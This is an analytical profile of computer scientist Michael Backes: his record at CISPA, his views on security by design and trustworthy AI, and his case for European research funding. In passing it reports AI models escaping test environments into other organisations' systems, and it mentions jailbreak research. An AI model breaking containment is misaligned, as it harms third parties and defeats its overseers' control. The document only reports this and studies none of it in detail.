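# Michael Backes's public views on AI security, trustworthy AI and cybersecurity policy

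## Who Michael Backes is and where his views are recorded

Michael Backes (born 1978) is a German computer scientist who works on cryptography, privacy and the security of machine learning. He founded the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, a publicly funded research centre for cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, and led it until September 2026. His main public claims are that engineers must build security into digital systems, including AI, from the foundations up, that Europe must lead in the research that makes this possible, and that research centres need open exchange across borders to do that research.

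Backes and CISPA parted by mutual agreement after an external audit, according to a notice on the centre's *Management* page. The regional newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported his departure on 24 September in *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026). He made nearly all his statements about AI policy before then, while he headed an institution with owners, a budget and a press office, so it is harder than usual to tell his own opinions from the institution's.

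### From protocol proofs to machine learning

Backes received his doctorate from Saarland University in 2002 with a thesis called *Cryptographically Sound Analysis of Security Protocols*. A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two machines do something safely over a line that others can tap, as when a browser and a bank agree on a secret key. At the time, researchers checked these protocols in two ways. Some assumed that nobody could learn anything from an encrypted message, or usefully alter it, without the key. This made the reasoning simple enough for a computer to check, but an encrypted message can reveal its length, and some real ciphers let an attacker usefully alter a message without reading it. Cryptographers worked with the real ciphers instead, and proved that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be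 hard. Their proofs were stronger evidence of security, but people had to write them by hand, and long handwritten proofs contain mistakes.

An analysis is "cryptographically sound" when a proof that assumes perfect cryptography also holds for the real ciphers. The hard part is finding the conditions under which it does.

After his doctorate, he went to IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. Saarland University appointed him professor in 2005, at the age of 26. CISPA's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his chair as Information Security and Cryptography. From 2011 he directed the Center for IT-Security, Privacy, and Accountability at the university, which the federal research ministry funded. Today's CISPA grew out of that centre and kept its initials.

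His official biographies show his turn towards AI. CISPA's older one, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h. c. Michael Backes*, dates from around 2021 and describes work on protocols, privacy, new kinds of attack, and software and network security, but does not mention machine learning. CISPA's later biography puts "trustworthy methods for machine learning" first, and most of the 2025 and 2026 papers on the same page concern ways of attacking or repairing language models. *Michael Backes*, the member entry at Academia Europaea, the European academy that elected him in 2025, also lists trustworthy AI first among his four fields and cryptography last.

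Backes's publication list supports this biography, although biographies of this kind are self-presentation. His authority varies with the subject, because he has worked on protocols and privacy for more than twenty years but on language models for a much shorter time, in papers written with colleagues. He may well be right that Europe should spend more on security research, but when he said so he was running an institution that depends on such spending.

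### What CISPA is and what its director could decide

CISPA is a non-profit limited company owned by the Federal Republic of Germany and the state of Saarland. According to CISPA's *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes* for 2024, the Federal Republic provides 90% of its basic funding and Saarland provides 10%. CISPA is a legally independent member of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's association of large national research centres, and was the 18th centre to join.

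CISPA's basic funding rose from 47.4 million euros in 2024 to 56.3 million in 2025, according to its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the annual accounts with a management report. Its staff had reached 705 people, including 43 senior scientists whom the centre calls faculty. The Saarland has committed up to 350 million euros to a new campus in nearby St. Ingbert, due to open in 2029.

This budget includes separate funding for a programme the centre gained in 2023, covering "core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The programme brought in about 9.8 million euros in 2025. In June 2025 the funders made it permanent at 7.35 million euros a year, a quarter less. CISPA reports that international reviewers gave both the centre and the programme their top mark, "Outstanding", that year.

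Backes, as scientific director and chairman, and Kevin Streit, as administrative director, were the company's two managing directors. German rules for state-owned companies leave day-to-day management to such directors "on their own responsibility". A supervisory board decides the general research goals and basic research and financial questions, and checks whether the directors act lawfully and spend sensibly. It met twice in 2024. Its members that year included the Saarland's head of government, a department head from the federal research ministry, an official of the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the head of Microsoft Switzerland. The ministry, the Saarland government and the BSI still have representatives on the board, while CISPA's *Members of the Supervisory Board* lists the chair as vacant.

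So the scientific director could not set the centre's broad aims alone, but he had a good deal of influence over its public image and its choice of partners. CISPA's *Organization chart in detail* places several departments in the director's office: one studies long-term trends and drafts policy recommendations, another handles relations with politicians, and a third develops partnerships abroad, including the contracts. But he held the post only as long as the shareholders wanted him to. On 22 June 2026 they commissioned the audit and released him from his operational duties until it ended. CISPA announced the decision in *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026).

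The centre is also legally a lobbyist. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists Backes among twelve people who represented CISPA's interests directly, and puts the cost of that work in 2025 at a little over 450,000 euros. CISPA declares that it lobbies on behalf of its two shareholders, and that it talks to ministry officials because they represent the federal shareholder or sit on its supervisory board, so the arrangement is slightly circular. Under donations, the same entry lists between 310,000 and 320,000 euros from Apple for a cooperation, and between 20,000 and 30,000 euros from OpenAI as an unrestricted research gift. These sums are small beside 56 million, but anyone reading a CISPA director on Europe's dependence on American technology companies should know about them.

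### Four terms that recur in his statements

*Trustworthy AI* is AI whose security, privacy and reliability somebody can justify to the people who depend on it. For example, if a program reads hospital scans, a patient would want reasons to believe that it still finds a tumour when a different machine took the picture, and that no outsider can extract other patients' data from it. A good average test score doesn't establish either. European Union guidelines also include fairness and human oversight in the term, so two people who both call for trustworthy AI may be asking for different things.

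*Security by design* means building protection into a system from the start instead of repairing flaws after attacks. For example, some messaging apps encrypt every message on the sender's phone, so a thief who breaks into the company's servers finds only scrambled text. If an app stores messages in readable form, its makers can fix many flaws and still have every message stolen through one they missed.

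*Digital sovereignty* is the ability of a state, or of Europe, to develop and control the digital technology it depends on. For a town that keeps its residents' register on a foreign company's servers, sovereignty depends on what the town could do if the company tripled its prices or a foreign government ordered the company to cut the service. The official *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* emphasizes being able "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", and explicitly rejects isolation and protectionism. This is a weaker demand than it may sound, because the town could choose among three American suppliers without anyone in Europe building anything. When Backes or CISPA uses the term, it helps to check whether they mean choosing technology or making it.

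*Research security* covers the measures that keep sensitive knowledge from reaching foreign states or others who might misuse it. A doctoral student who wants to send a new attack tool to a colleague abroad, for example, might first have to check whether the colleague's university is on a sanctions list. The problem is greater in cybersecurity than in most fields because much of its knowledge is *dual use*, with both civilian and military applications. A program that helps a software maker find and fix a flaw can also help an intruder find it. In 2024 CISPA offered its staff an online course on export controls, briefed its scientists on dual-use risks and, with five other Helmholtz centres, began buying software for checking sanctions lists. It reported these steps under compliance, one of the areas in which it admitted departing from the federal code of good governance. It explained that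 its compliance system was still growing along with the centre.

### How firmly each kind of source shows his own view

Texts under his own name are the best evidence of his views. One is Backes (2022), *Stellungnahme anlässlich der öffentlichen Anhörung am 26. September 2022*, a written statement to the Bundestag for a hearing on the EU's planned AI regulation and its bearing on competitiveness in AI and blockchain technology. It is on the centre's letterhead, and staff may have helped with it, but he submitted it as the named expert. Interviews are nearly as good. German newspapers commonly let interviewees approve their answers before printing, so a published answer can be smoother than what he said, but he will normally have agreed to it. English translations of his German texts and interviews also reflect the translator's choices.

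Quotations in press releases are weaker sources. Press officers often draft them for the person quoted to approve, so they are good evidence of what Backes was willing to endorse but poor evidence of how he thinks. In a release on the science news service idw announcing a partnership between CISPA and the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy, Backes welcomes the chance to "channel insights from cutting-edge research directly into the international security policy dialogue". He presumably meant it, but any institute director could have said the same, so little can be inferred from the wording.

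Backes is responsible for what he posts on his personal social media accounts, and those posts may be franker than a press release, but they seldom have room for an argument. His Academia Europaea entry links to LinkedIn and Facebook accounts in his own name, but the X handle it gives is the centre's, @CISPA, so posts there belong with the centre's other unsigned texts.

Those unsigned texts are the easiest to misuse. One example is the foreword to *CISPA Display*, the centre's 2026 yearbook, which collects short articles on its research and was published in German in February (CISPA, 2026). The foreword opens by naming democracy and reliable public funding as the two pillars of good research, and warns that both have proved fragile in other countries. It then argues that digital sovereignty now goes beyond economic competitiveness and concerns whether democratic societies can shape key technologies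 for themselves. It lists data security, trustworthy AI, robust infrastructure and "clear regulatory guard rails" among the building blocks of a European answer. It also expresses the hope that AI will be more of a blessing than a curse.

Much of the foreword sounds like Backes, who was director when it appeared, and the centre is unlikely to have printed one he opposed. But it is unsigned, and the imprint lists CISPA as the publisher and Sebastian Klöckner as the editor responsible and does not mention Backes. Klöckner is also acting head of a department in the director's office, but that connection does not justify quoting the text as Backes's own words. Quoting the phrase about guard rails that way, for example, would present Backes as personally calling for clear AI regulation. He may want that, but the foreword is evidence only that his centre called for it, in general terms, in February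 2026.

In its announcement of 22 June 2026, CISPA reported that Backes "supports this step and welcomes the special review", but did not quote him. This is his employer's account of his attitude to his own suspension, so it deserves caution.

Statements by Backes's colleagues do not necessarily represent his views. CISPA's senior scientists run their own groups and projects, including ELSA, a European network for safe and secure AI that Mario Fritz coordinates. Its aims overlap with what Backes has called for, but they are the network's aims and not statements of his own.

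### Where the record has gaps

Little is on record about Backes's views on the EU's AI Act. The 2022 statement deals with the draft, but no comparable statement by him has turned up on the final text, which the EU adopted in 2024 after long changes, particularly to the rules for general-purpose models. Likewise, as of July 2026, CISPA declared in the lobby register that its lobbying concerned no specific existing or planned law.

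Backes is also not known to have taken a position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the possibility that very capable systems escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties. A search devoted to that question could still find one, for example in a talk or panel discussion. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. They called for more research on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and for stronger containment, with the most dangerous models cut off from the internet by default. The signatories included at least two CISPA researchers, Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer, but not Backes, who had left the centre only weeks before. His missing signature is weak evidence of his views,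 since people don't sign letters for many reasons.

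## Why he wants security built into AI from the start

Backes first argued for building security into ordinary software, and later extended the argument to AI. The fullest version is in the Saarland Informatics Campus' *It is urgent that we break free of this arms race*, an interview by Gordon Bolduan for the magazine OPUS. The interview is undated but almost certainly took place in the summer of 2018. Bolduan mentions a "Summer of Cybersecurity" event a few days earlier, and the picture caption gives CISPA's name with the suffix "i.G.", for *in Gründung* ("being founded"). According to Helmholtz's *We research every aspect of information security*, a slightly later interview with Backes, the centre took that name at the end of 2017 and joined the Helmholtz Association on 1 January 2019.

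### The arms-race argument

When an attacker finds a flaw in a system already in use, the maker repairs it and the attacker looks for another. Researchers, developers and lawmakers respond case by case to the risks of whatever technology is current, without changing how flaws arise, so the repairs never end. Backes told Bolduan that it was urgent to break out of this cycle, and that researchers must instead "understand root causes, and research precise foundations for secure systems".

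He made the argument more concretely to Helmholtz around 2019. A virus scanner works from a list of known attacks, so it can't stop one that isn't on the list. Backes wanted instead to design systems that make attacks in general impossible. He said software has to be reliable enough to ensure safety where lives depend on it, as in a self-driving car.

Neither interview has a worked example, but a very common kind of flaw illustrates what he seems to mean. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 20 letters and then copies in whatever the user types. Somebody who types 500 letters overwrites the neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the program run their own commands. The maker can add a length check there, but programmers may have made the same mistake in hundreds of other places. A programming language that automatically checks every length prevents such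 overwriting throughout the program, so Backes's argument seems plainly right for flaws like this one.

Building security in from the start works less well where the defender doesn't control the system that does the damage. Theobald (2025) reported in *Reliable, Available, Trustworthy* that Philipp Dewald, who runs a start-up that detects deepfakes (faked recordings made with AI), called his own field a never-ending cat-and-mouse game at a CISPA event in October 2025. Redesigning the victim's computer can't stop a stranger from making a fake video on another machine. Backes also turned to detection rather than design when Helmholtz asked him about disinformation, and talked about comparing claims with a database of facts and recognising the patterns that bots leave.

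Backes also acknowledged that his goal was far off. He told Bolduan that an organisation that puts a lot of time and money into an attack will usually succeed, and that for systems already in use, warnings about attacks under way were often the best anyone could do. Asked whether there was a national solution for cybersecurity, he replied that there was no universal solution. He said restrictions that make attacks harder usually also reduce convenience or remove functions, and users then get round them in insecure ways. These statements are in tension with the hope of making attacks in general impossible, and with the "universal solutions" for software security that his group lists among its research topics. The most charitable reading is that he wants to eliminate whole classes of attack, one at a time, without expecting to prevent every attack.

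The argument is weakest where it moves from "repairs never end" to "so we need foundational research". Languages that check lengths automatically have existed for decades, but many makers kept using faster or more familiar ones that don't. For that flaw, makers lacked incentives more than knowledge. Ninja Marnau, then a senior researcher at CISPA, put much more weight on incentives in written evidence to a Bundestag committee. Marnau (2019), in *Fragenkatalog für die Öffentliche Anhörung am 11. Dezember 2019*, asked for a legal minimum of security for all IT products in the EU, with consequences for the liability of manufacturers and sellers. She also thought getting existing security technology into use was more important than building European rivals to foreign key products. The evidence is on CISPA's letterhead, but Marnau wrote it, and Backes may not have agreed with all of it.

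He also addressed how to put research to use, telling Bolduan that CISPA's results should lead to businesses and start-ups. He told Helmholtz that parts of his researchers' analysis software check the apps in Google's Play store for security problems around the clock. The software is useful, but it looks for flaws in finished apps, an approach he wants to leave behind.

Almost seven years after the OPUS interview, the argument came up again at the first CISPA Cyber Briefing, an event for politicians and businesspeople in Berlin on 18 March 2025. CISPA's own report of the evening, *First CISPA CYBER BRIEFING in Berlin* (Theobald, 2025), includes a sentence that rejects reacting case by case and studying symptoms instead of root causes. The sentence appears between two quotations from Backes but is not in quotation marks. Its wording is so close to that of the 2018 interview that it very probably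 gives his view, though perhaps in Theobald's words. The direct quotations from him are about German ambition in research, "disruptive" basic research and getting results into companies.

The phrase "security by design" came that evening from Mario Fritz of the ELSA network, not from Backes. Fritz told the audience that trustworthy AI is inconceivable without security, and that the goals must include guarantees and security by design. Backes would probably not object, but it was Fritz who explicitly extended the old argument about software to AI, and his demand for guarantees is stronger than anything in the remarks Theobald attributes to Backes.

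### What he means by trustworthy AI

Backes uses the word "trustworthy" without defining it. In CISPA's *Research Group Backes*, he writes that his group focuses mainly on the intersection of information security with AI and machine learning, and he uses "trustworthy" only for the processing of medical information. The longer German version, *Forschungsgruppe Backes*, is written in the third person and lists protocol design and verification, the protection of users' privacy and research into new kinds of attack.

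The medical case is probably the best guide to what he means, because he explained it to Helmholtz. Thousands of people give their data to a study, and researchers want to learn from the combined data without anyone being able to work out who has which illness. CISPA had set up a joint virtual centre with the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases to test methods for this on real cases. Together, this example and his remarks on self-driving cars give a fairly narrow idea of trustworthiness, in which a system keeps people's data private, resists attack and works reliably when lives depend on it. Neither example involves fairness or human oversight, which the EU's guidelines include.

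His group's recent papers cover a somewhat wider range of topics. Judging by their titles, one is about working out where somebody is from a picture, one about making autonomous AI agents malfunction, one about auditing companies that sell access to such agents, and several about hateful or otherwise unsafe images. So the group also studies harm that a model does to third parties while nobody is attacking it. It also works on jailbreak prompts, which are inputs that lead a model to ignore its safety rules. CISPA lists a 2025 conference paper of his on jailbreaking language models that newer ones have since replaced.

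Much of this work involves finding weaknesses in models that companies have already built, so it's fair to ask whether the group has left the arms race. The usual defence is that nobody can find root causes without first collecting failures. Cryptography did develop that way, with decades of broken ciphers preceding the proofs of Backes's early career. One of the 2025 papers, on finding and reactivating safety mechanisms that lie hidden in a model after further training, does address how the failure comes about. But collecting failures doesn't by itself produce a theory, and nobody has yet produced anything like the foundations he asked for in 2018 for language models.

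### Contact tracing, encryption and state access

The best evidence of Backes's own position on a policy question comes from the German debate in April 2020 over a contact-tracing app, which would warn people who had been near somebody with Covid-19. The dispute was about where the system should work out who had met whom. In a central design, phones send their data to a server, and whoever runs the server can reconstruct part of the population's social contacts.

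CISPA backed a decentralised design called DP-3T. Each phone records the Bluetooth identifiers of nearby phones in a list that stays on the phone. People who test positive can choose to release a key to their own identifiers. Every other phone downloads these keys once a day, compares them with its own list and warns its owner if there is a match. The server holds only what it sends to all users, so an attacker gains little by breaking into it.

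Backes signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* of 19 April 2020 with researchers from 26 countries. CASA, a security research cluster in Bochum, includes the full text in *Forscher-Verbund veröffentlicht offenen Brief zu privatsphäre-freundlicher "Corona-Tracking-App"* (2020). The signatories feared that a tool for the pandemic could gradually turn into surveillance of society at large. They wanted the apps to be voluntary, open to public inspection and technically incapable of collecting more than their purpose required. If a function could be built in several ways, they wanted the most private one that worked. They also urged governments to use only systems that protect privacy by design, rather than ones that are safe only if a trustworthy party runs them. Backes's wider argument rests on the same principle, that a well-designed system reduces how much people have to take on trust.

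A week later the federal government chose the decentralised approach, and Backes said he was "glad and grateful" that a solution friendly to data protection would soon be available across borders (CISPA, 2020). CISPA says it played a major role in the preliminary work, but this is its own account, and Google and Apple were already building support for decentralised apps into their phones.

Not everything CISPA did in this affair reflects Backes's own view. In an unsigned statement, *Contact Tracing App for the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (2020), CISPA said it had left PEPP-PT, an umbrella group for several tracing projects, on 18 April because of a lack of transparency and clear governance. The statement names Cas Cremers, another CISPA professor, as the head of the centre's DP-3T research. Cremers later said in an interview with CISPA that he and nearly 40 colleagues had also analysed the official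 German app's design for SAP and T-Systems, the companies that built the app.

In a 2013 interview published by the German federal government, *Interview Professor Michael Backes*, he was asked whether research could stop companies and intelligence services from recording people's communications. Backes replied that end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, would largely solve the problem. He saw no such remedy for what people type into a search engine. He said that data people give away willingly is generally lost, and that research can at best show them what might happen to it so they can decide whether to accept that. A tracing app that never collects the data is a better answer than he had in 2013, at least for services that can work without that data.

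Backes recommends encryption to users but has taken no known public position on whether the police should ever be able to get round it. Marnau preferred breaking into a single suspect's device, as a last resort, to weakening encryption for everybody. In 2025, around 400 scientists protested in a letter against EU plans to make phones search for images of child abuse. CISPA did not directly support the letter's demands but left its scientists free to speak out, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*.

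### Whether proofs can take the place of patches

For a long time, the practical objection to security by design was its cost. The most thorough approach is formal verification, in which someone specifies exactly what a program must never do and then writes a computer-checkable proof that no input will make it do so. This took 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and hardly any software maker can pay for that much work.

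Formal verification became much less expensive in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This strengthens Backes's argument, because it removes much of the excuse that such care is too expensive for anything but aircraft and missiles. Probably no one in Saarbrücken expected in 2018 that this advance would come from an American AI company using a language model.

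Each proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of them shows that test programs built from a certain library, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaws. In some libraries, Claude had to patch bugs before the property held and could be proved, so the work still included the kind of repairs that Backes wants to leave behind. Marnau pointed out in 2019 that state certification is limited because updates and outside code can introduce new flaws. Proofs have the same limitation unless somebody redoes them for every new version, which may now be realistic with AI writing them.

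Meanwhile most of the world's software has no proof, and its users depend on patches. CISPA's 2026 yearbook describes a study by Maria Hellenthal and colleagues of outdated websites that run on WordPress, the most widely used program for building and managing sites. According to the yearbook, regular updates are the best defence for such programs, but more than half of the installations don't get them. In 19 interviews, owners and professionals gave reasons such as the fear that an update would break something, the cost, and contracts that left nobody responsible for maintenance. Backes could fairly cite this as evidence for his view, since a defence that needs millions of people to act promptly will keep failing. But site owners would also have to install a verified version of the same software as an update, so it wouldn't protect sites that still run the old one.

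Learned models are a harder case, because a proof needs a precise statement, such as "This program never reads memory outside its own area." "This model never helps anyone break into a hospital's network" isn't precise enough, since the same answer that helps an attacker may help the hospital's own technician. The model's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers set in training rather than lines of code that a programmer wrote for a reason, so one can prove that the software multiplies those numbers correctly and still not know what the model will answer. Researchers have proved narrower things about small networks, for example that changing a picture's pixels by less than a certain amount won't alter the label, but such proofs are far from a guarantee about how an AI agent with a web browser and a password will behave.

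Engineers can verify the container around the model, the software that controls which files it may open and which computers it may reach. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, from October 2026, makes a similar argument, though not about proofs in particular. It concedes that the escapes of that year could be seen as a failure to make models predictable or as a lapse in ordinary security practice. According to the letter, people's ability to predict what a model will do is still limited, so developers have to weigh that uncertainty against how much they let an internet-connected model do. This seems the most defensible version of security by design for AI at present, but it faces the difficulty that Backes described in 2018. A model with no internet connection can't book a flight or answer an email, and people who want those things done will be tempted to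 connect it.

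## How he thinks Europe can catch up in AI and cybersecurity

Backes also makes an economic case for foundational research. In February 2025, just after Germany's parliamentary election, Helmholtz (2025) published a short newsletter article by Backes advising the next government on how to catch up in AI. It is the clearest recent statement of his policy views because he signed it alone and had room to make an argument, while most of his other statements from that year are quotations in press releases.

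### Faster horses

In *Germany and Europe must have the courage*, Backes calls AI and cybersecurity the main drivers of growth in this century. He argues that progress in them comes in jumps. A new concept makes systems so much better and cheaper that new markets open, many older approaches become obsolete "virtually overnight", and the winner takes all. So he thinks a country can't rely on passing established knowledge to companies, which is how he describes the technology transfer that German politicians have favoured. Instead, he wants the state to fund deep research that looks beyond current needs, cut bureaucracy radically and stop paying for programmes that fall short of international standards.

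He compares this to the shift from horse-drawn carriages to cars. A government that wanted better transport in 1880 could have paid breeders for faster horses. Each grant might have brought a small improvement, but nearly all of these gains would have lost their value once cars were good enough. In AI, the equivalent might be a grant that helps factories install software built on last year's methods. Backes also wants research turned into products, but he objects to transfer without new ideas behind it.

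The history of the car fits his argument less well than he suggests. Carl Benz patented his motor car in Mannheim in 1886, but by the 1920s American factories made most of the world's cars, because Ford and others had worked out how to build them cheaply. Similarly, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI built the first hugely popular product on it. So a country can make the breakthrough and still miss much of the profit. If the assembly line was also a new concept, as Backes could answer, then "concept" covers almost any large improvement and is little help to a research ministry deciding what to fund.

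He also moves rather quickly from AI in general to his own field, writing that advances in the foundations of "trustworthy information processing" will be the decisive factor for competitiveness. He gives no evidence that trustworthiness usually decides who wins, and companies have sold many AI systems whose reliability nobody can vouch for. His claim may be true for hospitals and self-driving cars, where a buyer can hardly use a system without good reasons to trust it.

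### What the investment figures show

To show how far behind Germany is, Backes cites OECD figures for investment in AI start-ups in 2023: 54.8 billion dollars in the US, 18.3 billion in China and 2.2 billion in Germany. The US total is about 25 times Germany's, but the US has about four times as many people, so investment per head was about six times as high, at about 160 dollars against 26. In China it was about 13 dollars per head, half of Germany's figure.

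The total matters more if the winner really does take all, since training a leading model costs the same in a small country as in a large one. The per-head figure better indicates how willing a country's investors are to back such companies, and on that measure Germany is well behind the US, but not hopelessly. The totals also suggest that the US should be compared with the EU rather than with Germany alone. The EU has more inhabitants than the US, and Backes writes about "Germany and Europe" throughout, but he gives no European figure.

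A bigger problem is that these figures measure money for companies, while the article mainly asks for money for research. More research doesn't by itself bring in investors. Backes addressed this in a longer version that he wrote with Jörg Rocholl, president of the European School of Management and Technology in Berlin, and that the newspaper Handelsblatt printed on 19 February 2025. *Three key steps to achieving a breakthrough in AI in Germany* (Rocholl and Backes, 2025) proposes a public risk fund that would give start-ups with disruptive ideas at least 20 million euros each. The model is the European Research Council, which awards large grants to individual scientists after expert review. Selection would be strict but quick, and founders would only have to file a report at the end.

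They also estimate that Germany would need 15 billion euros of venture capital a year to match international standards. Rocholl, a professor of finance, may have contributed these proposals, which do not appear in the article that Backes signed alone, but Backes signed both articles.

Germany has moved slowly in this direction. Rocholl and Backes welcomed the WIN initiative as a first step. Its investors have promised 12 billion euros by 2030, or about 2 billion a year if spread evenly. According to the *WIN Initiative 10 Punkte Maßnahmenplan* from KfW, the state development bank, a few people in the start-up world complained that the extra money had not yet reached the market, and the bank replied that some investors needed time to prepare. In December 2025 KfW Capital (2025), the bank's venture arm, announced around 2 billion euros for funds that invest in AI, biotech, climate technology,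 defence technology and other "deep tech". Even if all of it went to AI in a single year, Germany would still be far short of 15 billion.

### What he told Merz, and what CISPA stood to gain

*Federal Chancellor Friedrich Merz visits CISPA* (Theobald, 2025) reports that Backes stressed to Merz, during his visit in the summer of 2025, how much Germany's digital sovereignty depends on disruptive research in cybersecurity and trustworthy AI. In February Backes had argued that research brings prosperity and had not mentioned sovereignty. In his quotation on CISPA's page he makes both arguments, calling excellent research the foundation of digital sovereignty and promising innovations that "open up new markets". He therefore seems to mean that Europe should make key technologies itself, not only be free to choose among suppliers.

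Merz called CISPA's research a driving force for structural change in Saarland and in Germany. The researchers showed him an early warning system for cyberattacks, a way to test vehicle control systems by measuring their power consumption, a deepfake detector and a drone-monitoring system. These are mostly practical tools, which is understandable in a demonstration for politicians, but they are not obviously the new concepts that Backes thinks decide the race. Merz opened his government's High-Tech Agenda that October, and there is no known evidence that Backes influenced it.

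Backes's recommendation to move money from weaker programmes to internationally excellent ones would probably have benefited his own centre, CISPA. It does the kind of deep research he wants the state to fund, and it said in a release on idw that it expected its top marks of that year to have a major impact on its "funding trajectory". He may still be right, since people who run research centres often know better than ministries which programmes are poor. But he named no programme that should end and didn't say who would judge. Reviewers tend to reward research that already looks excellent, and for years many experts dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI.

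Other German research leaders ask for similar things. Cyberagentur (2025), a federal agency that funds security research, also called for less bureaucracy. ATHENE, a rival cybersecurity centre, presents AI in its *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* as a second chance for a country that never became a leader in computing. They may all be right, but their agreement adds little evidence because they share Backes's interest in the outcome.

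### Partners in Berlin and Munich

In the Helmholtz article, Backes named CISPA's partnership with ESMT as an example of how to turn research into economic value. CISPA would supply the research, and the business school would supply knowledge of companies and investors. The partnership's only known results are the joint article and the first CISPA Cyber Briefing, held at the school a month later. ESMT has since announced that it wants to establish a cybersecurity innovation hub with the company Merck by 2030, according to ESMT Berlin's *DEEP and Merck launch strategic partnership to strengthen Europe’s cybersecurity* (2025).

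CISPA (2024) announced a research agreement with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in December 2024. Under the agreement, the two would appoint professors jointly, and the university would give honorary professorships to leading CISPA scientists. The university gave Backes an honorary title on 6 November 2025, according to idw's *CISPA-Director Professor Michael Backes receives TUM Distinguished Affiliated Professorship* (2025).

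By then the partners had extended the agreement to start-ups. "We have decided to make Munich a central location" for joint research and transfer, Backes said in the CISPA (2025) announcement. The choice makes business sense. TUM (2025) says its start-ups raise more than a billion euros a year, and according to Startup-Verband (2026), the German start-up association, founders set up more start-ups in Bavaria in 2025 than in any other German state. Saarland is near the bottom for start-up density, as Toscani (2026), a leader of the conservative opposition there, complained in a position paper. He added that Saarland had about 10 patent applications per 100,000 inhabitants in 2023, compared with about 46 in Germany as a whole.

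But Saarland is paying for CISPA's new research campus in the hope that the centre will help replace the state's declining industries. If CISPA's best ideas become companies in Munich, Germany will gain as much as Backes promised, but Saarland will gain less. Little more than two weeks after the Munich announcement, he presented a new plan for start-ups in Saarland, which suggests he wanted the state to benefit too.

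### The start-up fund and the innovation campus

In a signed foreword to an October 2022 issue of CISPA's magazine, Backes wrote that transfer needs space for innovation, finance that suits founders, and large companies that settle nearby and offer long-term prospects. He wrote that he had been able to tick off all three that year, with an innovation campus in St. Ingbert, a venture capital fund of 50 million euros and a partnership with Airbus. Four years later, none of the three had clearly delivered what he described.

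In March 2022, under the headline "CISPA Venture Capital Fund Raises 50 Million Euros", CISPA (2022) announced that Backes had signed a memorandum of understanding with Sustainable & Invest, a Frankfurt investment company. Such a memorandum usually states an intention, and the money had not yet come in. Eighteen months later, Müller (2023) reported in *CISPA Venture Capital Fonds is launched* that the company had raised capital from private investors, but did not say how much, and that seven start-ups were pitching to a jury. The fund's manager told Müller (2023), in *Focus on cybersecurity*, that talks and detailed checks of the most promising ones would follow. That October, all seven were going through those checks, according to Müller (2023) in *Cybervize*. No completed investment by the fund is publicly known. CISPA's *Startups and Entrepreneurship* now points founders to public programmes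 and private investors and does not mention the fund.

Start-ups from CISPA's incubator, which coaches founders and helps them apply for grants, found money elsewhere. The document software company DocuWare bought natif.ai in 2024, which CISPA (2024) celebrated as the incubator's first sale. Kertos, which automates the paperwork for data protection and AI rules, raised 14 million euros in September 2025, and NetBird, which sells secure access to company networks, raised 8.5 million a few months later. *14 million euros for Kertos* (Müller, 2025) and *CISPA Incubator Records Second Series A Success* (Baus, 2026) list the investors, and the CISPA fund is not among them. Kertos and NetBird had also each received nearly 800,000 euros in federal grants with CISPA's support.

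These are real successes, but they don't fit his theory very well. NetBird built its product by making WireGuard, an existing open-source technology for encrypted connections, easier to use. CISPA does not trace NetBird or Kertos to a discovery by its own researchers. Both products look more like good applications of known methods, close to what Backes calls "faster horses". But the incubator only started in 2019, and deep research can take much longer than that to reach a market.

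CISPA first announced the campus in 2019 as a place where start-ups and established firms would work beside the researchers, and in a release on idw (2023) described it as "already emerging". In 2025 the Saarland government dropped the concept. CISPA (2025) then announced that Backes had found a private developer, Peter Gross Bau, to build it on another site in the town, with room for about 600 workplaces. Klöckner (2026), in *CISPA Campus Brings Together Research and Innovation in St. Ingbert*, gave it a new name, the CISPA Venture Campus, but it was still at the planning stage. The state-funded research campus next door, a separate project, is further along. CISPA (2026) reported that Backes and others laid its foundation stone on 30 April 2026, with completion due by the end of 2028.

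Airbus was supposed to move onto the innovation campus. Airbus (2022) announced a joint centre for cybersecurity and trustworthy AI that would start work that year. It was expected to grow to around 100 experts within three years and eventually create more than 500 jobs. No later count of those jobs is known.

Backes isn't solely to blame for a state government's change of mind or an investor's caution, and he rescued the campus plan when he could have let it go. But he repeatedly presented agreements as results, so his confidence that German research could quickly produce new industries should be treated somewhat sceptically. His approach was not unusual in practice. Fraunhofer, Germany's large organisation for applied research, backs its own venture fund, TT49, meant to turn research into products at an early stage.

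### Whether ideas matter more than computing power

Backes opens his article with Stargate, an American project to build data centres for up to 500 billion dollars, as a sign of how seriously other countries take AI. Its backers are betting mainly on computing power, which Backes doesn't list among the things Germany needs.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, put much more emphasis on computing power. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about a week before the Handelsblatt article, she announced a 20-billion-euro fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. She argues, roughly, that European researchers have plenty of ideas but too few machines to try them on. The Helmholtz Association also advertised a new scheme to let companies use its supercomputers, in the same newsletter that carried Backes's article.

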